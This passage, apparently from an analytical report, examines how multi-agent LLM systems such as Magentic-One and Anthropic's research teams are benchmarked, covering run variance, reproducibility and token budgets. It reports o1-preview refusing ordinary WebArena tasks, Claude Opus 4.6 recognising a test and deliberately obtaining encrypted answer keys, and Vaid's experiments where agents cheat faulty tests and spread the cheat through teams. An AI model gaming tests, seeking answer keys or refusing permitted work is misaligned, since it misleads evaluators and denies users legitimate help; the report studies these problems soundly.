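Here b − c is 17, so the gain is significant if no more than 75 of the 300 tasks were solved by only one of the two teams. That is plausible for two versions of the same team, but Fourney and colleagues could not check because GAIA does not reveal results for individual test tasks.

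*AutoAgent* (2025), a paper on another agent system, lists leaderboard scores for GAIA's 165 public validation questions: 36.97% for the GPT-4o team and 46.06% for the team with o1-preview. Over both sets, the teams solved 158 and 190 of 465 questions, which raises z to about 2.2. Adding o1-preview therefore probably helped, although the validation results are less reliable because developers often tune their systems on those questions.

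The developers reported no WebArena score for the o1-preview team because they thought the model's refusals made a fair comparison impossible. The model refused many of the tasks, including 26% of those on the code-hosting site and 12% of those on the shop's administration pages. One refused task was simply to create a new group and add some members. Leaving out the score is reasonable when comparing the two models' abilities, but someone choosing a system to use would want the refusals counted as failures.

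### Overfitting and the advantage on hard tasks

WebArena has no hidden test set, so developers can adjust a system on the same tasks it is later scored on. To measure this effect, Fourney and colleagues split the tasks into a validation set and a test set. They assigned each template to a set effectively at random, by hashing its number, so all variants of a template stayed together. They debugged on the validation set and ran the test set once. Magentic-One solved 148 of 422 validation tasks (35.1%) and 119 of 390 test tasks (30.5%).

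They interpret the drop as a sign of "at least mild over-fitting". But the z-score for the difference is only about 1.4, even before allowing for related tasks, so the test tasks may just happen to be harder. On GAIA, both versions of the team also scored higher on the public questions than on the hidden ones. But so did another system, Langfun, which *TapeAgents* (2024) lists at 54.5% on the public questions and 49.3% on the hidden ones. The public questions may be easier, or several developers may have overfitted to them.

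30.5% is the better estimate of how Magentic-One would do on new WebArena tasks, because the reported 32.8% includes the tasks used for debugging. Other systems may have gained from the same kind of tuning, but without a similar split in their results, nobody can tell how much.

The developers also observe that Magentic-One seems to compete better on hard tasks than on easy ones. They suggest that the overhead of orchestration helps on tasks with many steps but creates more chances for error on short ones. The AssistantBench results fit this explanation. With o1-preview, the team trailed the best rival by 7.6 points on easy tasks and led it by 1.5 on hard ones, although that lead is well within the noise.

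The GAIA results suggest the opposite. The o1-preview team was one point ahead of omne on Level 1, the easiest, and about 4 points behind on Levels 2 and 3. On WebArena, Fourney and colleagues write that Magentic-One lost to WebPilot mainly on the forum, apparently the easiest site. But it lost by just as much on the code-hosting site, where its success rate was only 28%. These results don't establish an advantage on long tasks, which would be a good argument for using a team.

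### What the ablations can show

The ablations used the GPT-4o team and GAIA's validation questions. In the first, the developers replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one from AutoGen, Microsoft's library for building agent teams. The replacement only chose which agent acted next, without keeping ledgers, making plans, checking for progress or loops, or giving the workers instructions. Performance fell by 31%. In the other ablations, the developers removed workers, and performance fell by between 21% (Coder and ComputerTerminal) and 39% (FileSurfer).

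Fourney and colleagues don't state whether these are percentage points or shares of the original score. The figure plots the number of tasks solved, and the full team's leaderboard score of 36.97% settles the question. A drop of 39 points from there would put the score below zero, so the percentages must be relative. If the ablations started from the same 61 correct answers as the leaderboard entry, the results were roughly these:

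| Team | Reported drop | Tasks solved, of 165 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | | 61 | 37% |
| Without Coder or ComputerTerminal | 21% | 48 | 29% |
| With the simple orchestrator | 31% | 42 | 25% |
| Without FileSurfer | 39% | 37 | 22% |

The drops are therefore about 8 to 15 percentage points. If the samples are treated as independent, the drops for FileSurfer (z ≈ 2.9) and the orchestrator (z ≈ 2.3) are statistically significant, but the drop for Coder and ComputerTerminal (z ≈ 1.5) is not. A paired analysis would be more sensitive, and it was possible because the answers to the validation questions are public.

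Removing FileSurfer also removes the file viewer. Many GAIA questions come with an attachment, and a single agent without a file viewer would fail them too. The results by task type fit the simpler explanation that scores fell because a needed tool was missing. The team without FileSurfer did worst on file tasks, and the team without WebSurfer did worst on browsing tasks.

The remaining agents sometimes worked around the loss. When they could not run a program, FileSurfer read the code and predicted its output. When they could not open a PDF, they looked for an online viewer. The drops in score may therefore understate how much the tools matter. To test whether a separate file agent helps, one would have to remove FileSurfer and give its viewer to another agent. If the score stayed the same, the team would need the tool but not the extra agent.

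The orchestrator experiment avoids this problem because the workers keep all their tools. It is decent evidence that planning, tracking and clear instructions help a team, though it changes all three at once, so it can't show which matters most. But it compares one team with another, and a lone agent can also write a plan, keep a list of facts and check whether it is repeating the same steps. The missing experiment would give one GPT-4o agent the browser, file viewer, code runner and a ledger, with the same token budget as the team.

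Fourney and colleagues call the comparison of multi-agent and single-agent setups a key question for future research. They defend their own design by noting that most of the other top systems were also multi-agent. This is weak support, because the leaderboard may only reflect what developers chose to build that year.

Single agents soon did well on GAIA too. *TapeAgents* reports that its single agent, which plans, searches the web, runs Python and reads files, beat Magentic-One. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) reports that a single agent scored 64.24% on the validation questions, compared with 46.06% for Magentic-One. That agent used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the 18-point gap can't be credited to using a single agent.

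*MiroFlow* (2026) later compared single-agent and multi-agent versions of one framework. It reports that the single-agent version did better on GAIA's validation questions, while the multi-agent version generally did better on the other two benchmarks. The suggested reason for the GAIA result is that the tasks run in sequence, so one agent's mistake passes to the next, which lacks the details needed to catch it.

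### How the team failed, and at what cost

Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o write a post-mortem of each log to find out why runs failed, then label the causes and merge similar labels. The most common label was for agents repeating an action that wasn't working, such as the same failed web search. The second was for agents declaring a task complete without checking the result, and the third was for clumsy navigation of websites.

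The inner loop is largely meant to catch the first two problems, since two of its five questions are about repetition and progress and another is about whether the task is complete. GPT-4o may often have answered these questions wrongly. If so, a stronger model might get more out of the same ledgers, or might need them less.

The labels may be unreliable. One example, filed under poor communication, has two agents opening order histories at the same time, but the orchestrator calls only one worker at a time. GPT-4o may have invented some details in its summaries, and Fourney and colleagues do not report checking its labels against human judgement.

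Most tasks took dozens of model calls, and a single task could cost several dollars and take tens of minutes. The developers did not measure cost formally, so the comparison with GPT-4 alone also has no common budget. They add that including worker agents a task doesn't need can distract the orchestrator and may lower the score.

### Magentic-One since 2024

*Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) uses Magentic-One as a baseline for a system that runs several such teams in parallel. It uses the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whereas Microsoft used the May version, so "Magentic-One with GPT-4o" can refer to two different systems.

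Microsoft has stopped adding features to AutoGen, the library the original team was built on, and now releases only fixes, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. The team's design survives in the replacement, Agent Framework. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced a stable version in July 2026, with a manager that still keeps a progress ledger and makes a new plan when the team stalls. Developers now supply their own workers and models, while the standard manager uses prompts from the 2024 paper. Microsoft's documentation warns that performance outside the original design is "untested", so the 2024 scores are little guide to how such a team will perform.

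Microsoft's researchers have also moved towards fewer agents. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* describes a 2026 system in which one small model does most of the old team's jobs, including planning, writing code and using the terminal, and hands only browser tasks to a second model. The researchers designed it for small models that can run on a user's own machine, and the announcement doesn't compare it with the five-agent team.

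The top entry on GAIA's official leaderboard, dated June 2026, scored 93.36% on the hidden test questions, compared with 38% for Magentic-One and 92% for humans. It combines GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and two other models. Its name ends in "v22", which suggests many earlier versions, and repeated submissions can gradually fit a system to a test even when the answers are hidden. The 55-point improvement over Magentic-One reflects both newer models and a different scaffold, as does Magentic-One's own lead over plain GPT-4.

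## What happens when the same agents are run again

Most published success rates come from a single run. Repeating the run shows how much the score depended on luck, on the state of the web at the time, and on details the developers did not report.

### Two GAIA agents that scored lower the second time

*OAgents* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reran Open Deep Research, an open-source agent that used OpenAI's o1 model, on GAIA's 165 public questions. The agent's published success rate was 55.15%, and the rerun reached 49.70%, or nine fewer correct answers. It got seven fewer at Level 1, two fewer at Level 3 and the same number at Level 2.

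*OAgents* calls this a "significant degradation" and takes it as a sign of poor reproducibility. Nine questions are weak evidence for that, and it isn't clear that both scores belong to the same program. The paper cites a project by the company LangChain but labels the rerun "Smolagents", which is Hugging Face's agent library. Hugging Face has its own agent called Open Deep Research.

The other agent was OWL, in which one agent asks questions and another works out the answers. Its listed score was 58.18%, and the rerun reached 53.33%. The rerun scored lower because it allowed one attempt per question, while the listed figure counted a question as solved if any of three attempts solved it.

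The size of this effect depends on how consistent the system is. Suppose a system attempts four tasks three times each:

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass |
| B | pass | fail | pass |
| C | fail | pass | fail |
| D | fail | fail | fail |

The average success rate, called pass@1, is 6 of 12 attempts, or 50%. The share of tasks solved at least once in three runs, pass@3, is 75%. The share solved every time, pass^3, is 25%. Each run scores 50%, so the totals look stable even though the system solves only one task in all three runs.

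With more runs than attempts, evaluators can average over every possible choice of attempts. If a system solves a task in c of m runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. A task solved in 2 of 10 runs adds 0.2 to the total for pass@1, but 1 − 56/252, or 0.78, to the total for pass@5. It adds nothing to pass^5.

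A user can achieve an agent's pass@3 rate only if they can recognise the right answer among three attempts, which on GAIA requires the answer key. A team that makes three attempts internally and chooses one without the key can fairly report the result as pass@1, although it has used roughly three times the compute.

Developers often mix these figures. *OAgents* lists AWorld, an agent from Ant Group, at 61.81% with one attempt and at 77.58% under an unknown metric. It adds that some developers merged several runs and still called the result pass@1. Papers have continued to list different metrics side by side. For example, the GAIA comparison in *Autogenesis* (2026) includes a published 87.27% for an agent called Alita, with a note that this is a pass@3 figure.

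*OAgents* has the same problem itself. Its headline score of 73.93% is pass@3. The paper compares this with 71.52% for Langfun and 70.30% for another system, without establishing that those scores also allowed three attempts. Its pass@1 score was 66.67%, below both. Even that score includes some retries, because the experimenters let the model answer again whenever it gave an empty answer or wrote "Unable to determine". Retrying is defensible when a website is down, but a system without this rule would lose points for the same answers.

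Small differences in tools can affect scores as much as the number of attempts does. When the researchers changed only the software that reads web pages, their GPT-4.1 agent's score rose from 44.20% to 51.52%. Few papers describe their page reader in enough detail to copy, so a repetition that follows the published architecture exactly could still differ from the published score by several points.

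### How far scores move when nothing changes

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs when the model, scaffold and settings stay the same. They tested twelve configurations, combining three models, two scaffolds and two settings for randomness, and ran each one ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. For each configuration, the best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. One agent built on the model Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4%, so a developer who compared its worst run with its best would have seen a 5-point improvement even though the system hadn't changed.

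The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points on the 500 coding tasks. Luck averages out less over GAIA's 165 public questions, so if they are about as unpredictable as the coding tasks, the standard deviation there would be 1.5 × √(500/165), or 2.6 points. For the difference between two runs, it would be 3.7 points. Open Deep Research's drop of 5.45 points is about 1.5 times that, so it could plausibly be due to chance.

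More runs reduce only part of the uncertainty. For one of the coding agents, which averaged 34.4%, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run, and the standard deviation between its runs was 1.5 points. Squaring both figures shows that about half of the variance came from chance during the run and the rest from the choice of tasks. Even a thousand runs would leave a standard error of 1.5 points for the agent's success rate on similar tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance due to differences between tasks. Here it would be about 0.5. A value near 1 would mean that the agent solves or fails the same tasks in nearly every run.

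The same agent solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. Bjarnason and colleagues treat these figures as optimistic and pessimistic limits around the average. Users who can test each result, as programmers often can, may get close to the higher figure by retrying. The lower figure is the relevant one when an unattended agent has to work every time.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, provide evidence from GAIA itself. They ran the 165 public questions five times with each of 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. If p̂ is the share of the five runs that solved a task, the task's consistency is

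(2p̂ − 1)²

A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1. A task it solves in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one it solves in three of five scores 0.04. Scores are slightly too high with so few runs, since even a task the agent has a 50% chance of solving each time averages 0.2.

Consistency was low for all 15 models, and small models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. They also calculated an overall reliability score from consistency, how well an agent copes with altered conditions, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. On GAIA, this score barely improved over 24 months of model releases, although accuracy rose considerably.

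Neither study included a multi-agent team. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to vary more because small differences have more time to grow. Teams usually make more model calls, so their runs might vary more too, although an orchestrator that checks its workers' results might reduce that variation. Until someone runs a team and a single agent many times on the same tasks, there is little reason to assume that their scores are equally stable.

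### Why the same agent does something different

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software normally samples one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Results still vary at zero because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how a server groups its requests, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first.

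In one repair task, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one proposed searching for a particular class, and the other proposed checking the source code. The first run searched a single file and inserted its fix in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. Temperature zero is a poor way to make an evaluation repeatable, because it did not narrow the spread of scores and it lowered one agent's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

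The wording of the task has a similar effect. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled tool errors well, but many did worse when the instructions were rephrased. A developer who tidies up a prompt between two runs may change the score without meaning to.

**Websites and search results.** *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) lists the agent's location, the time of the run and temporary changes to a site's servers as reasons why results on the live web vary. Search engines also rank pages differently. When *OAgents* added four search sources to Google, its score rose from 51.52% to 55.15%. The gain is only six questions, so it may be partly noise, but a change in Google's ranking could plausibly have an effect of similar size.

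**Blocked pages and crashes.** *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used a language model to search 1,634 run logs for obstacles outside the agent's control, such as a crashed browser, a missing file or a software package that would not load. It found them in these shares of tasks:

| Benchmark | Failed tasks | Successful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56% | 2% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44% | 28% |
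| CORE-Bench (repeating published computations) | 40% | 11% |

These figures don't mean that the agents would have solved 40% or more of their failed tasks if they hadn't hit an obstacle. An agent can hit an obstacle on a task it could not have solved anyway, and the researchers did not replay runs with the obstacle removed. The AssistantBench figures are also partly circular, because the label there was applied to runs that ended without a final answer, and such runs can hardly succeed. The label left out runs that were stuck repeating a step or had reached the step limit. The researchers checked samples of the model's other labels by hand, but not this one.

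The logs show that access to websites affects scores. One agent could not open a review site it needed and answered from what the model had learned in training. Another could not get past a property site's bot defences. The same agent might get through if it ran from a different network or a month later.

**Different models under the same name.** Together AI, which hosts models, switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version the day it came out and kept the old name. Anyone who ran half a benchmark before the switch and half after it tested two models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* also found that OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts, could by default send one request to a copy of a model stored at 4-bit precision and the next to an 8-bit copy.

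Once a provider withdraws a model, other laboratories can't rerun a system that used it, even if they can rebuild the scaffold. The best *OAgents* results, for example, came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since retired.

**Software updates.** When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it removed an option that many scaffolds relied on, and those scaffolds stopped working until their developers changed the code. LiteLLM, a library that connects agents to different companies' models, recognised reasoning models by OpenAI's older naming pattern, so it could not adjust GPT-5's reasoning until someone updated it. Freezing every library avoids such surprises, but the frozen software eventually stops working with new models.

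Some of these failures never appear as errors. If an agent exceeds a company's request limit and neither waits nor reports the problem, the harness receives no answer and counts the missing answer as wrong. A team that sends many requests at once probably reaches such limits sooner than a single agent, and would then lose points for reasons unrelated to how well its agents work together.

Conflicting instructions can do the same. AssistantBench tells agents to return an empty answer if they can't find the information, while the Leaderboard's browsing scaffold told them to mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Some agents followed the scaffold and added an explanation, which the scorer graded as an answer. Others took the benchmark's instruction not to guess so literally that they withheld answers they had already found.

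### Answers that agents found instead of working out

The errors discussed so far could raise or lower scores, but contamination, meaning access to the answers in training or during a run, mostly raises them. So does tuning a system on GAIA's public questions. *OAgents* gave its planner advice drawn from records of past failures, which raised the score from 51.52% to 66.06%, by far the largest gain from any of its planning changes. It does not report whether those failures were on the same 165 questions. If they were, some of the 14.5-point gain probably reflects familiarity with the test.

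*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found eight cases in the AssistantBench logs where an agent came across the correct answer in a copy of the dataset or in a research paper. In two of the three cases it describes, the agent noticed the answer but did not use it. In the third, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised that the page belonged to an AI benchmark and then set out to check the answer elsewhere. Finding an answer therefore doesn't necessarily raise an agent's score, but AssistantBench has only 33 public questions, so a single copied answer can add 3 percentage points.

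The same inspection uncovered a worse problem in τ-bench, the test of customer-service agents. An agent in the benchmark's official code gave the model worked examples, some of which came from the test itself. The researchers could not have found this error from success rates alone. They had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent when they found it, and they discarded the results.

Anthropic's tests on BrowseComp come closest to comparing contamination in single agents and teams. The revised system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's evaluations, describes a better check for what Anthropic calls unintended solutions. Using this check, Anthropic found three more in the best single-agent run and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It found 11 in the multi-agent run. When Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions, the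 team still solved eight, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

The multi-agent team's lead was 2.84 points both before and after the corrections. The corrected figure slightly favors the team, since only the team got a second try. If all 11 answers had counted as wrong, its lead would have been 2.2 points. Either way, the leaks that Anthropic caught explain little of the advantage.

The rates are further apart, at 0.87% of questions for the team and 0.24% for the single agent. Samsen Knowledge's *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, attributes the gap to the team's higher token use. That makes sense, because an agent that reads more pages has more chances to find a leaked answer. But the counts are small, with 11 cases for the team and 3 for the single agent, and a split at least that uneven would occur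 about 6% of the time if leaks were equally likely in both configurations. The single-agent count also includes only cases that an earlier check had missed, so the real gap may be narrower.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, on two of the 1,266 questions the model worked out that it was taking a test, identified which one and deliberately obtained the protected answers. Both cases occurred in the multi-agent configuration. They can change the score by at most 0.16 percentage points, but they show that protecting an answer key may not be enough once models are this capable.

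In April 2026, a Berkeley team tested how high an agent could score by exploiting weaknesses in benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's agent scored about 98% on GAIA and 100% on six of the other benchmarks without solving any tasks. A very high success rate therefore can't by itself establish that a system did the work. The result isn't evidence that other published scores are dishonest, because the researchers built their agent specifically to exploit the benchmarks.

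### How cheating can spread inside a team

Agents in a team read each other's work, so a shortcut found by one agent can spread to the rest. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail the test or report the fault.

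When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

No honest solution could pass the faulty test, so the success rate of a benchmark that relied on it would be the share of agents that cheated. Lone agents would score 7% and agents that could see an accepted cheat would score 94%, and the difference would look like a large benefit from teamwork.

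In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated too, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. An experimenter who tells only the team what code will be accepted could therefore create a difference in cheating and mistake it for an effect of the architecture.

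Review caught nearly all the cheats but did not stop agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, still cheated. They may have learned the method from the record regardless of its label. Agents also seem to have treated acceptance as permission, since they copied the same code more often when it was marked as accepted. Warnings from honest teammates were more effective. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, but only 12 when there was one warning and 2 when there were two. But when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

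An agent's history also affects whether it cheats. After seeing a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. Of new agents that took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated. Clearing workers' histories, as Magentic-One does after it stalls, might limit how much cheating carries over.

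The results may not transfer directly to GAIA or BrowseComp, because all the tasks were programming problems, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and agents on GAIA do not see which answers have been accepted. Models also differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Still, if an orchestrator accepted a leaked answer from one worker and wrote it into a shared ledger, the answer would spread to the whole team in much the same way. Anyone comparing a team with a single agent should check both sets of logs for shortcuts before crediting the team with a higher score.

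### What repeated runs, fixed documents, hidden tests and logs can fix

Repeated runs deal with sampling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points at the 5% significance level, each system needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / d²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ at 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each system and a 1-point difference takes 36, as Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate. On GAIA's public questions, with the rough estimate of 2.6 points, a 5-point difference would take 5 runs and a 2-point difference 27. At the $122 and $666 that the Leaderboard paid for GAIA runs with two Claude models, 27 runs would cost between about $3,300 and $18,000 per system.

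Few evaluators pay for repeated runs. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) attributed the lack of error bars in agent evaluations to high costs, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) still relied on single runs for most of its results. Five runs of each system would be a reasonable minimum for comparing architectures. Differences of a point or two are rarely worth investigating on a benchmark of this size.

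Running the agents repeatedly in one afternoon does not show how their results change over months. Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting at intervals and deliberately varying the conditions. When comparing two systems, it also helps to alternate their runs, so that a website outage or an unannounced model change affects both.

Testing agents on a fixed set of documents, as BrowseComp-Plus does, keeps changes in the web and the search engine from affecting the results. It also lets experimenters check the documents for leaked answers in advance. Results can still vary because of randomness in the model or changes made by the company that hosts it. A fixed set also excludes some of the work that web agents have to do, such as finding another source when a page is blocked. Fixed documents work well for experiments on architecture but are less useful for predicting how a product will perform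 on the open web.

Hiding a benchmark's answers prevents developers from tuning directly on them, but it doesn't stop the answers from leaking, as the BrowseComp cases show. It also makes independent analysis harder. Outsiders see only totals for GAIA's hidden questions, so they can't calculate how consistent a system is.

Logs are probably the most useful way to find mistakes that nobody thought to look for. They exposed the leaked τ-bench examples, the conflicting instructions and the borrowed AssistantBench answers. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) proposes that every evaluation publish full logs, exact software versions and confidence intervals. But publishing logs can leak a test's questions and answers. For this reason, *ChromaFlow* (2026), which reports an agent's results on GAIA's Level 1 validation questions, withholds the task text, the system's answers and the raw logs. This protects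 the benchmark but prevents readers from checking the runs. Developers could instead give auditors private access to the logs and publish whether the system passed or failed each question in each run, identifying questions only by arbitrary numbers. These results would reveal no answers but would be enough to calculate consistency and run paired tests between systems.

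## Anthropic's research system and the Stanford test at equal token budgets

Repeated runs and good logs can establish that a team scores higher than a single agent, but they don't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that teams use more tokens. Anthropic has reported some of the largest gains from teams, and it attributes most of the variation in its BrowseComp results to token use. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), from Stanford University, compared single agents and teams under the same limit on thinking tokens, and the single agents usually did as well or better.

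### A lead agent and parallel subagents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 post, describes the software behind Claude's Research feature. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan to memory, because its context window is truncated once it passes 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, each with its own part of the question and its own context window. They search in parallel and report back to the lead agent, which decides whether to order more research. A final agent adds the citations.

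A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. Anthropic doesn't give either score. The figure is presumably relative, because a gain of 90.2 percentage points would mean the single agent scored below 10%. A relative gain of that size could be a rise from 40% to 76% or from 10% to 19%.

One test question asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team of agents divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. This task suits a team unusually well because an agent can look up one company without knowing about the others.

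Anthropic does not report giving the two systems equal budgets, and the multi-agent system probably used far more tokens. Anthropic's agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. The 90.2% gain therefore combines the effect of a much larger budget with whatever the team contributed.

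Anthropic also analysed what explained performance on BrowseComp. Three factors together explained 95% of the variance: the number of tokens used, the number of tool calls and the choice of model. Tokens alone explained 80%. The share of variance explained is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is an observed score, ŷᵢ is the score predicted from the factors and ȳ is the average score. R² is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average every time.

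The 80% figure depends on how widely each factor varied in the data. If some runs used a hundred times as many tokens as others while the models were all similar, tokens would explain nearly all the variation. Tool calls also add tokens, so the two factors overlap, and the share attributed to each depends on which enters the calculation first. The same post reports that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget, so the remaining 15% doesn't mean that the model matters little.

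Architecture is not one of the three factors. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on a problem. Critics of these systems believe something similar, but they and Anthropic disagree about whether that counts as an advantage of the architecture.

### Later Claude models, alone and in teams

Anthropic has since published single-agent and team scores for several newer models:

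| Model (date of the figures) | Test | Alone | Team | Gain in points | Token limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | internal search test | 74.8% | 92.3% | 17.5 | not published |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | BrowseComp | 83.7% | 86.6% | 2.8 | different |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June 2026) | BrowseComp | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 | not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | BrowseComp | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 | not stated |
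| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | BrowseComp | 90.5% | 93.6% | 3.1 | similar limits, unequal use |

Anthropic doesn't report matching the systems' actual token use for any of the five. The BrowseComp gains are probably not noise, since they exceed the margin of error for such a difference (between 2.1 and 2.8 points), although the Opus 4.6 gain barely does. A 3-point gain in 2026 isn't evidence that teams have stopped mattering, because gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%. The Opus 5 team eliminated about a third of the single agent's failures, compared with a sixth for Opus 4.6.

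In the Opus 4.5 test, Anthropic varied the model in each role. The orchestrator could not search and had to work through subagents. With Opus 4.5 as orchestrator, the system scored 87.0% with subagents running the small Haiku 4.5 model, 85.4% with Sonnet 4.5 and 92.3% with Opus 4.5. Replacing the orchestrator with Sonnet 4.5 while keeping the Sonnet subagents lowered the score from 85.4% to 66.5%. Switching the orchestrator changed the score by 18.9 points, compared with at most 6.9 for switching the subagents.

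A team in which Haiku did all the searching also beat Opus working alone by 12.2 points, so stronger workers can't explain the gain. It came from either dividing the work or reading more, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell which without token counts.

Anthropic did publish limits for Opus 4.6. The single agent could use up to 10 million tokens, and the software summarised its record whenever the record reached 50,000 tokens. In the team, the orchestrator had a limit of 1 million tokens and each subagent had room for 200,000, but Anthropic stated no limit for the whole team. Raising the single agent's limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens helped considerably on the hardest questions. The choice of model mattered more than the higher token limit or the team. At the same average token use, Opus 4.6 scored 20 points higher than Opus 4.5, about seven times the gain from using a team.

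A team score can also distort comparisons between companies. R&D World lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 84.4% on BrowseComp without stating its configuration. Opus 4.8 scores 4.1 points higher than that as a team and 0.1 points lower as a single agent.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the most detailed comparison, covering two kinds of team. In one, five or ten agents all see the whole task, have the same tools and can message each other, and one of them coordinates and submits the answer. In the other, a lead agent can search and can also start any number of subagents, which see only its instructions. The ten-agent team scored highest.

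Each agent had a limit of 1 million tokens, so the ten agents together had the same 10 million as the single agent with the largest budget. Even with equal limits, a team can use more tokens, because a single agent stops when it has an answer, often well below its limit, while a team has nine other agents using tokens in the meantime. The cost per question rose with the number of agents. Anthropic describes this as a trade-off, with teams able to reach a given score faster but at a higher cost.

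Anthropic compares its teams only with single runs, but ten agents that all see the whole question also have ten chances to find the answer. A fairer baseline would be ten independent runs, with the model choosing among their answers. If that also scored 93%, the messages between the agents would add almost nothing to the score.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 tests teams of agents on a programming benchmark and leaves out BrowseComp, presumably because scores there had little room left to rise.

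### Why messages can lose information

Tran and Kiela begin their case for single agents with a theorem. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's running record, and M the messages that agents in a team pass to each other. If the agents write their messages from C, M can depend on Y only through C.

Mutual information, written I(Y; C), measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that processing C cannot create new information about Y:

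I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Suppose the answer is equally likely to be any of four towns, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. The full record identifies the town and removes both bits. If a worker reports only that the town is on the coast, which is true of two of the four, the report removes 1 bit. An agent that sees only this report will be right at most half the time.

The next step is from information to error rates. Take any method of answering from M. An agent that has C could write the same message to itself and apply the same method, so it would be wrong equally often. It could also use details that the message left out. If Pₑ is the lowest error rate that any method can achieve, then

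Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M)

The proof is correct, but it applies to the best possible use of C, and real models fall well short of that. It also doesn't include a token budget. The theorem leaves out the work a model has to do to extract an answer from information it already has. In Tran and Kiela's own experiment, raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 thinking tokens raised the single agent's average accuracy from 29% to 42%. The proof's reasoning would imply that the extra thinking was useless, because a model produces its thoughts from the question and what it already knows, so they can't add information about the answer.

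Tran and Kiela allow for imperfect use of the record. If the text is long or full of irrelevant material, the model may effectively see only a degraded version of C, which may contain less information about Y than M does. A team could then do better than a single agent if its messages keep the important details and leave out the rest. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that single agents will lead when records are clean, and that teams will catch up as records get worse or when teams use more computing.

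### One agent against five kinds of team

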